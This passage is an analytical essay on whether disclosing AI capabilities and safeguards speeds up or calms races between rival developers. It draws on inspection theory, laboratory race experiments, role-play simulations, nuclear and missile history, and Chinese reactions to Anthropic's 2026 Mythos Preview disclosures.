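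Their leading case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To be certain that the programmes had stopped, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Their inference followed the unravelling argument, but Saddam had a different reason for silence, and the mistake contributed to a war.

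Weakness can be as sensitive as strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing it would have weakened France's faith in Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count those from outside.

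The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can reduce the conflict. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

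Coe and Vaynman argue that a rival can exploit what an inspection reveals by building more weapons as well as by invading, so their argument extends readily to a race. AI looks like a hard case by their criteria, because the same computers serve civilian and military purposes, and evidence of what a model can do often appears alongside the methods that produced it. A developer that voluntarily publishes a system card also gets less in return than a state that accepts inspections under a treaty, because the developer's rival promises nothing.

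A trusted third party could inspect a developer and report only whether it had kept to an agreement. METR's access to Anthropic resembles this, although METR assessed research speed and was not enforcing a deal with a rival. A Chinese company would have to believe that an American evaluator was neutral and that nobody had infiltrated it. Iraq had reason to doubt the UN inspection teams, which the CIA had infiltrated.

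### How far to believe a developer that calls itself dangerous

Checkable evidence matters so much in these models because developers can easily make false claims. A developer may win customers by sounding powerful. It may also gain by sounding dangerous, if this leads to regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. War on the Rocks describes similar pressure on defence start-ups, which oversell to attract investors and then exaggerate further to keep their valuations rising. Their claims also help adversaries to model American capabilities. Adversaries who believe the exaggerations may prepare for weapons that don't work yet, much as Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missiles alarmed Americans.

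As with a new safeguard, a claim of danger is weak evidence if the developer would probably have made it even if the model were harmless. Suppose a developer would call a dangerous model dangerous nine times out of ten, and a harmless one eight times out of ten. A reader who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should raise that estimate only to 53% after hearing the claim. Slantchev similarly thinks that a simple assertion of strength can't persuade an opponent, because a weak state could make the same assertion just as easily.

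*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) identifies an exception. A statement that requires no sacrifice can still be informative if being believed is dangerous. A threat may provoke the other state to prepare, so a state that makes one anyway is probably serious. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's admission deserves more weight if it could bring a ban or a lawsuit than if it merely impresses buyers. But many admissions do both. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that it might soon cross its own threshold for accelerating AI research. That warning carried legal risk if it was misleading, but companies also have reason to list too many risks in such filings, because investors can sue over one that was left out.

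Withholding a model on safety grounds isn't always better evidence than a statement about it, because a developer gives up little if few people would have bought the model. A safeguard that blocks paying customers for months is harder to dismiss as advertising. Results that outsiders can repeat deserve the most trust. A developer that expects to release a model soon has reason to describe it accurately now, because outsiders will be able to test its claims. They can't do this for models that will stay internal, so a rival should discount claims about those models more heavily unless an evaluator with real access confirms them.

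Discounting claims too much is also dangerous. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* recounts how extravagant advertisements for patent medicines raised sales until customers realised that any firm could make such claims and stopped believing them. If AI developers exaggerate often enough, rivals may ignore an accurate warning that a model needs better safeguards.

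## Experiments on how people race when they can see a rival's position

Economists and other researchers have paid people to race against each other to test whether they behave as race models predict. In the experiment closest to the AI case, players choose between safety and speed, but every player can see the rival's position. Other experiments hide the rival's position from some players, but they measure how much people spend or invest, not how careful they are.

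### Choosing between Safe and Unsafe

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more per round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

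Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and general appetite for risk to predict how often people chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, even though two players in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7 units each, compared with 59 if they both always chose Safe.

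The summary statistics clearly show that the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, although the caption of the paper's main figure says the opposite. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the group later and recruited different people for it. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The paper's better-known findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players who had last chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Their odds of switching were about 1.83 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

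The effect of being ahead is less certain, so the evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thin. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. But this figure applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. The same analysis implies that a lead made a player slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe if that player had just done so. In the simpler regressions, which estimate one average effect, a lead also made Unsafe slightly more likely.

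The evidence that players followed their rivals is stronger but not conclusive. The preregistered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives an odds ratio of only about 1.33 (p = 0.057).

Even if players who fell behind did become more reckless, fear of losing may not be the reason. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose should always have chosen Unsafe, which paid more and carried no risk for that player. AI development differs from the game in this respect, because a developer that is far behind can still cause an accident.

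### What the players could see

After each round, the players saw each other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The three groups differed only in the maximum risk, so no group raced without this information. The experiment is evidence about how people react to gaps they know about, but it can't show whether hiding the gaps would have made them more or less careful, which is the question that matters for disclosure.

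The players also learned how careful the rival had been, not just how far ahead it was, which is more than players learn in the race models' public-information case. They reacted more reliably to the rival's care than to its lead. If developers behave similarly, news that a competitor has dropped a safeguard could do more damage than news of its test scores, and a credible account of a new safeguard could make rivals more careful.

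### Contests that hide or reveal the rival

In *Procuring New Ideas*, Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026) varied what players knew about their rival. They had 324 students in Hamburg play 60 short tournaments each. A player paid 1 point to draw a random "idea" worth between 1 and 10, and could then pay 10 more points to draw again. The better idea won a prize of 20, 40 or 100 points. Before deciding whether to draw again, a third of the students learned nothing about their rival, a third learned who was ahead, and a third learned the exact value of the rival's idea.

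Learning who was ahead did not detectably change average investment. Learning the exact value as well raised the probability of investing by about 7 percentage points when the prize was 20, but had no statistically significant effect at the two higher prizes.

Both leaders and followers invested more when the gap between them was small, even though the size of the gap should not have mattered in this game. A follower whose rival holds a 7 has to beat a 7, whether the follower's own idea is a 6 or a 2. For a given leading idea, each extra point in the gap cut the odds of investing by about 8% for leaders and 11% for followers. Compared with students who knew only who was ahead, those who knew the exact values increased their investment most when the two were nearly level. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that revealing a close race makes people compete harder.

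Information about rivals can also lead contestants to spend less. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) reports an experiment in which 123 students in fixed groups of three competed 60 times for a prize of 1,000 points. In some groups, players divided the prize in proportion to what each had spent. In others, one player won the whole prize in a lottery, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to their spending. After each contest, some players learned only their own result, while others also learned what their rivals had spent and earned. The table shows average spending in the last 30 contests, as a percentage of what rational players who don't mind risk would spend.

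| How the prize was awarded | Players saw only their own result | Players also saw their rivals' |
|---|---|---|
| Shared in proportion to spending | 98% | 119% |
| All to one player, by lottery | 166% | 113% |

Seeing their rivals made players spend more when the prize was shared, but it reduced spending by a larger amount when a lottery gave the whole prize to one player. When the prize was shared, the biggest spender usually earned the most, and players who could see this tended to copy. In the lottery, players who couldn't see their rivals kept overspending to the end. Their groups spent more than the prize was worth in 59% of the later contests, compared with 26% when players could see their rivals. Selling AI models is more like the shared prize, since several companies can do well at once, while a race for a lasting military advantage is more like the lottery.

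Fallucchi and colleagues then let players in a new lottery contest choose whether to spend publicly or privately, at the same price and with the same effect on their chances. Players spent mostly in private. Average group spending in the last 30 contests was 1,196 points, close to the 1,110 in the groups that could not see rivals, and far above the 752 in the groups that could. Players would have kept more of their money if everyone had spent publicly. This suggests that voluntary disclosure may not last even where it would benefit every competitor, though the result comes from only ten groups.

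Other contests show smaller or conflicting effects. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, ran a two-stage auction in which both bidders paid but only the higher bidder won. Between the stages, players learned their rival's exact bid, only who was ahead, or only whether the rival had bid above a certain level. The researchers detected no effect of the type of feedback on total bids. In theory, if one player leads by 30% of the prize's value, each player should stop bidding with 30% probability. Large gaps discouraged real players less than the theory predicts. Every version gave players some information about their rival, so the experiment doesn't compare disclosure with secrecy.

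Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, showed theoretically that a public leaderboard can reduce effort in a contest with a fixed end date, and their laboratory results largely agreed. By contrast, Bossard and colleagues cite an estimate that Kaggle, a data-science competition website, would receive 21% fewer submissions without its leaderboard. They suggest that prize size explains the difference. In their model, information encourages effort when the prize is small relative to the cost of competing and discourages it when the prize is large. That would make openness less worrying in a race for an enormous prize, but their experiment found no significant drop in investment at the highest prize.

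### Close rivals in patent races

The race models predict that rivals cut safety most when they know they are nearly level. Patent-race experiments test a related idea, that close rivals work hardest. Zizzo (2002) tested a standard theory of such races in *Racing with uncertainty* and found only limited support for it. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers close behind them, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

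*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a clearer pattern from a later experiment in which players had complete information. Players worked hardest when tied, less hard when ahead, and least when behind.

These results and the Hamburg tournaments moderately support the idea that people compete harder when they know the race is close, though competing harder doesn't necessarily mean cutting safety. Fernández Domingos and Han measured safety, but their regressions test whether Unsafe play rises or falls steadily with a player's lead, so they could miss a peak when the players are level. None of these experiments directly tests the models' main prediction about close rivals.

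### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games come closer to the politics of AI, but they make it much harder to tell what causes what. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, and can keep their research secret or make it public. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 of the games included some players with expertise in AI or its governance.

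When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing the most advanced kind of AI. In the example Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, China and Tencent launch a cyber operation after learning of Alphabet's project, either from public research or by spying, so secrecy would not always have prevented the attack. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

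Public research in the game also gives rivals something to build on. In another example, several companies rush to train the most advanced AI after one breakthrough becomes public. Although this looks like evidence against publishing, the racing may have come more from proliferation than from disclosure of who was ahead. Teams also often deceived each other, and the few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly commonly broke down when a team secretly defected.

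The facilitators also noticed that military build-ups could be less destabilising than build-ups of cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams could see each other's military build-ups but could hide their cyber power, which would favour openness.

These findings rest largely on the memories of three facilitators who had helped design the game. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they ran no matched set of games in which all research stayed secret. "Almost always" is therefore their impression rather than a count. The games can show how a rival might respond, including by sabotage, which the race models leave out, but they can't establish how often publication would cause that response.

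### From small prizes to shared disasters

The laboratory players were students or online workers with little at stake. In the Safe and Unsafe game they earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and players in Hamburg earned about €22 for 75 minutes. Each person decided alone, whereas a company's decisions involve many people. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but they also make winning more tempting.

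A harder problem is that one player's setback in the Safe and Unsafe game did not harm the other, while the main worry about AI is a disaster that harms everyone. Shared danger could make players more or less cautious. A player might be reluctant to overtake a careful rival by taking risks that could ruin them both, or might decide that caution is pointless because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway.

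The game's payoffs also made losing almost as bad as a setback. Over a race of average length, a loser would earn roughly 5 to 18 units and a successful winner about 120. That corresponds to an enmity (e) of roughly 0.85 to 0.95 in the 2013 race model, so the results may have little bearing on developers that wouldn't much mind a rival's success.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency next. A useful version would hide the rival's progress from players in half of the pairs and let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

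## Disclosure and silence in nuclear and missile competition

In 1939 a few physicists in New York tried to persuade laboratories in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission, because they feared that Germany would use the results to build a bomb. Over the next 25 years, American and Soviet leaders repeatedly had to decide what to tell each other about their nuclear weapons and missiles. The stakes were far higher than in any laboratory game, but nobody can observe how a rival would have acted without a particular disclosure, so each case requires considering what else could explain the rival's reaction.

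### Physicists stop publishing on fission

A chain reaction can continue only if each uranium nucleus that splits releases enough neutrons to split at least one more. In March 1939, groups in Paris and at Columbia University found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his Columbia colleagues to hold back their papers. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading physicists in Britain and a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate.

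The French team refused to join the secrecy pact. They doubted that everyone would keep such an unprecedented agreement, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money for their work on nuclear power. Secrecy also seemed pointless because an American news release had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced the French result.

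In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

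This is the clearest example among these cases of a publication starting rival programmes. But the paper disclosed a property of uranium, not how far France had got, so publishing it was closer to proliferation than to capability disclosure. German physicists already knew about fission and could have made the measurement themselves.

Fission research became secret in stages. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain began withholding papers on it when war broke out in September 1939. Americans mostly kept publishing until June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee first. Within weeks the committee was censoring all American fission research, with no government involvement. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American, Soviet and German scientists were publishing major insights on fission as late as 1942, which contradicts this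 chronology for the Americans and the Germans.

The secrets the Americans kept included a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon would work. German physicists later measured carbon incorrectly and rejected it. They relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

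Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian David Holloway gives other reasons for the German failure in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). Germany's nuclear scientists were divided, and when the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what a bomb would cost, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The minister concluded that the scientists weren't serious.

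### How much Flyorov's letter mattered

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped start the British bomb project, retold the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995.

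Flyorov took the silence as bad news, as in the unravelling argument, and he was right. But the silence could have had an innocent explanation, since American physicists might have moved to other war work, as most Soviet physicists had done in 1941. The secrecy was also public knowledge. *Time* reported the "voluntary censorship" of American science and noted that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

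Soviet spies had obtained better information earlier. A British scientific committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Its report reached Moscow that October, six months before Flyorov's letter, but nobody acted on it. Holloway attributes this to the German army's advance on Moscow and to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, who suspected disinformation. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria thought the British and Americans might be luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end.

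On 28 September 1942, Stalin ordered uranium research to resume. The order, *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942, Wilson Center translation), gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a bomb was possible. When he issued it, Stalin had received both Flyorov's letter and further intelligence, some of it about German work.

Peierls was unsure whether the letter alone would have made a difference. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the secret reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. A Wilson Center summary credits both Stalin's scientists and his spies.

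The letter was probably a minor cause. Flyorov already believed that the Soviet Union needed nuclear research and had failed to convince his colleagues or officials, so the silence mainly strengthened his existing case. The absence of papers from a public journal may also have given officials who distrusted their spies independent evidence, though this is conjecture.

Open publication had also prompted appeals of this kind. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), Maslov urged military use of atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad.

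The Soviet response to this information was small until the Americans used the bomb. In May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for about 400 more people. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible, and by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but the bombing changed his priorities because it showed that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it.

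### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of how it had built the bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, described which methods of producing bomb material had worked, though Smyth wrote that secrecy had forced him to omit many interesting developments. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought newspapers would soon reveal the broad picture anyway, and he wanted to set a limit on what his staff could say. Critics at the time objected that the broad picture was what a rival would need as a guide.

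A Moscow publisher issued a Russian edition of the report in 1946. Peierls writes that the report helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods. They also had a better source in Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. He had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb two months before the report came out.

Even so, the Smyth Report had uses that the stolen documents lacked. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his staff where his information came from, but anyone could read the report. Soviet physicists also had to check what Fuchs had told them, and an official American account could help. Nobody can say how many months it saved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, although Kurchatov had originally aimed for 1947.

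The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. The Princeton edition, published in September 1945, left this sentence out, but the Russian edition included it. The American physicist Arnold Kramish concluded in 1948 that Soviet readers had studied the report in great detail and noticed differences between the editions. If so, the deletion drew attention to the fact it was meant to hide. But a British edition of 1945 also kept the sentence, so the Russian translators may have taken it from there.

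Publication discloses a capability only if a rival reads it. Kramish and Melville Ruggles, at the research organisation RAND, later traced the early Soviet atomic programme largely through Russian scientific journals in the Library of Congress. Time reported that the journals had lain there almost undisturbed while American officials expressed astonishment at Soviet progress.

### Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Each side had known about the other's satellite programme, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry. After the launch he gave new priority to Vanguard, the much-delayed American satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an example of a close rival reacting to public information, since the first American satellite followed less than four months later.

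The United States hurried to respond to Sputnik. Its Vanguard launch attempt failed in December 1957, and Explorer 1 reached orbit on an army rocket in January 1958. The country had already planned to launch a satellite during an international scientific year that ran until the end of 1958, so Sputnik probably changed the date by months. Sputnik had a larger effect on budgets and public fear, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent.

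Sputnik is better evidence that disclosure speeds up a rival than that it makes the rival careless. A rocket that explodes on its launch pad is embarrassing but does not endanger the other side, whereas an accident with a more dangerous technology might.

### The missile gap

Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the actual count was about 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

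Boasting only partly explains the error. Roswell Gilpatric, deputy secretary of defense from 1961, later explained that the estimates had rested on Soviet goals and plans rather than actual capabilities, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*. American politics also contributed. In December 1957 the *Washington Post* reported on the secret Gaither Report under a headline about "grave peril". *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects that report to the missile-gap charges of the 1960 election campaign and to the military programmes of the Democrats who won it.

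Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that belief in a Soviet lead caused a rapid American build-up, to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. But by their own figures, the United States had only about 40 when it learned that it was ahead, so it built more than 95% of the missiles after discovering the error. Some were presumably already on order, but the military services, the manufacturers and a president who had promised greater strength all had reasons to continue.

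Even earlier, parts of the American government had not believed that the Soviets were ahead. The American Prospect (1994) describes American plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, which were begun in 1957 and based on a growing American lead in land-based missiles. Military and intelligence leaders presented an assessment of these plans to President Kennedy in July 1961.

The wartime atomic bomb project began because American scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and it continued after that fear proved unfounded. By one estimate that Holloway cites, the German project involved only about 1,000 people. By the end of 1944, an American mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project went on to its first test in July 1945. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.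 Emery-Xu and colleagues present this statement as a letter to President Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.

In both cases, an honest account of the rival's weakness might have prevented much of the competition if it had come early enough, but it had little effect on large programmes already under way.

### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States did not have to take "Kremlin boasts" at face value. According to a report reproduced by Real Time 1960s, he said American nuclear forces were so powerful that an enemy who provoked their use would be committing "an act of self-destruction". Time noted that the State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech.

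The disclosure was deliberate. Gilpatric told WGBH that the administration wanted to reassure allies and to show Khrushchev that it didn't feel weak, particularly after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs that April. The United States and the Soviet Union were also in a crisis over access to Berlin.

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and that he could no longer bluff. A letter from Columbia University to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, now in the National Library of Medicine, sums up the message as "we know what you have" and adds that the speech would have driven a Soviet intelligence officer "up the wall". The administration reinforced the message with detailed briefings to NATO governments, including some it knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

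Some argue that the speech helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had used imaginary missiles to put pressure on the West, and on this account he needed real ones quickly once the Americans had exposed the bluff. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory but many shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba, and in 1962 he sent some there. The defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the speech, accepts some blame for "greasing the skids" toward the crisis in an excerpt from his memoir posted as *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022).

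There are good reasons to doubt that Gilpatric's speech led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion and strengthen his position over Berlin, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. He would have had all these motives without the speech. Gilpatric told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he regarded the Cuban missiles as an important tactical step that would complicate American policy on NATO and Berlin, not as a major strategic move. His account is weak evidence of what Khrushchev intended, since it is an American's reading of Soviet aims.

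Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already told reporters informally, early in 1961 and before the speech, that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House. The military imbalance would have worried Khrushchev even if no American had mentioned it, so the speech can explain only the effect of his no longer being able to hide his weakness. It plausibly contributed to his decision, but the case that it was decisive is weak.

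### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without authority from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about these locks, because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted.

Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans shared "basic designs". Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when states share nuclear safety technology, describes them sharing only the general concept. The difference matters because a Soviet engineer could design a coded lock from the concept without seeing an American weapon.

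Ding argues that the early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without exposing weapon secrets. Engineers built later locks more deeply into the weapons, so explaining how they worked would have meant explaining parts of the weapons too. The safest time to share a safety technology may therefore be early, while it is still simple and separate from the system it protects.

Disclosing the locks did indicate that the Americans worried about losing control of their weapons. But the disclosure gave a rival little to exploit, and it may have reassured the Soviets that an unauthorised American launch was becoming less likely. It's harder to say how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to keep control of their weapons.

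AI safeguards also vary in how much a developer reveals by explaining them. A developer can explain the idea of a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests without revealing much about the model behind it. A training method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback would be harder to explain without revealing more about the model, because the method also makes the model more useful.

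### The cases against the models' predictions

The race models predict that competitors cut safety when they learn they are nearly level, and relax when they learn they are far apart. The historical cases only partly support this.

| Case | What the models suggest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | A close rival takes more risks | The United States hurried, with little sign of greater danger to others |
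| Missile gap | Nothing, because nobody in the models can bluff | Americans overestimated their rival, and kept building after they learned the truth |
| Gilpatric speech | A wide, public gap calms the race | Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year |
| South Africa's secret bombs | Hidden capability can prevent a race between close rivals | No race followed, but no close rival was competing |

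The Gilpatric speech is the hardest of these cases for the simple models to explain. In the 2013 model, a state that is behind by 40 missiles to 4 should give up, but Khrushchev found a quick way to narrow the gap, which the model doesn't allow. His behaviour fits better with the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which a larger gap is more dangerous between bitter enemies. That comparison is still loose, because the danger in Cuba was war, while the models are about accidents with a new technology.

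South Africa is a weak example of successful secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it secretly built six nuclear bombs without starting a race, despite hostile relations with both superpowers. (They call the weapons thermonuclear, but these were simpler fission bombs.) The superpowers already had thousands of warheads, so six bombs gave them little reason to race. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States suspected the programme and embargoed nuclear fuel exports to South Africa.

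Emery-Xu and colleagues also use fission research to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published freely. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily in secret, but war had broken out in the meantime. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but supported it now because the country was "essentially on a war basis". Enmity and decisiveness rose together, so we can't tell from this case which of them ended the openness.

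None of these cases offers much evidence that disclosure made a competitor less careful. The best candidate is the first atomic test, which went ahead although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By then, the scientists had calculated that this was very unlikely. Fear of a hidden German programme also pushed them, so if they took too great a risk, secrecy was part of the cause.

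A few cases like these can refute a universal claim, such as that a wide public gap always calms a rival. They can also reveal possibilities that the models leave out, including bluffs and programmes that outlast their original purpose. But they can't establish how often disclosure makes a race worse. Even if rivals raced harder after only 55% of disclosures, they would do so after all five in a random sample about one time in 20.

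These cases are also much less informative than a random sample. Historians write about Sputnik because so much followed from it, and they seldom write about disclosures that rivals ignored. Sputnik, the missile gap and the Gilpatric speech belong to a single rivalry and partly caused one another, so they hardly count as three separate observations. Only the locks involved telling a rival about a safety measure, which is the kind of disclosure most like a safety publication, while the other cases concern discoveries, weapons and boasts.

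## How rivals responded to AI safety disclosures in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Foreign rivals could not try the model, so they learned about it mainly from documents that Anthropic published for safety reasons. Chinese officials, companies and researchers commented on it extensively over the next six months, while also reacting to American export controls and to Anthropic's campaign to hold back Chinese AI. The order of events therefore helps show what they were responding to.

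### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

*Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the restricted release. Anthropic would give Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic added that such abilities were another reason the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, so the document also contained a message for China.

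*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account published the same day, gave rivals more detail. The researchers had asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit overnight and had one by morning. A thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw.

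Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. That may have been the most useful detail for competitors, because it implies that any developer whose models keep improving at coding will eventually get the same ability.

Rivals had reasons to believe Anthropic's claims. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them, but it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let outsiders check later that it had the evidence in April. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* drew on about fifteen benchmarks and called the model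 a major advance in developing exploits. On 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Anthropic published its disclosure about AI improving itself, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June. The company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it warned that the eightfold increase overstated the gain in productivity. In one test, Mythos Preview made a small AI training program run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in Axios'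 *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), said the company wanted to give people, particularly lawmakers, "a sense of what's coming".

Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off everyone who was not an American national, and Anthropic took both models offline for all customers, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The April documents told rivals about the cyber abilities roughly nine weeks earlier than a June release alone would have. Anthropic could hardly have stayed completely silent, since more than 50 organisations had the model and it was reporting flaws to the people who maintain the software. But without the June essay, outsiders would have had little evidence about Anthropic's internal use of AI.

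### Chinese alarm about a cyber weapon

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a Beijing conference on 24 June that China needed its own Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he compared the model to a nuclear weapon and wanted a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent. He also complained that American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even look at it.

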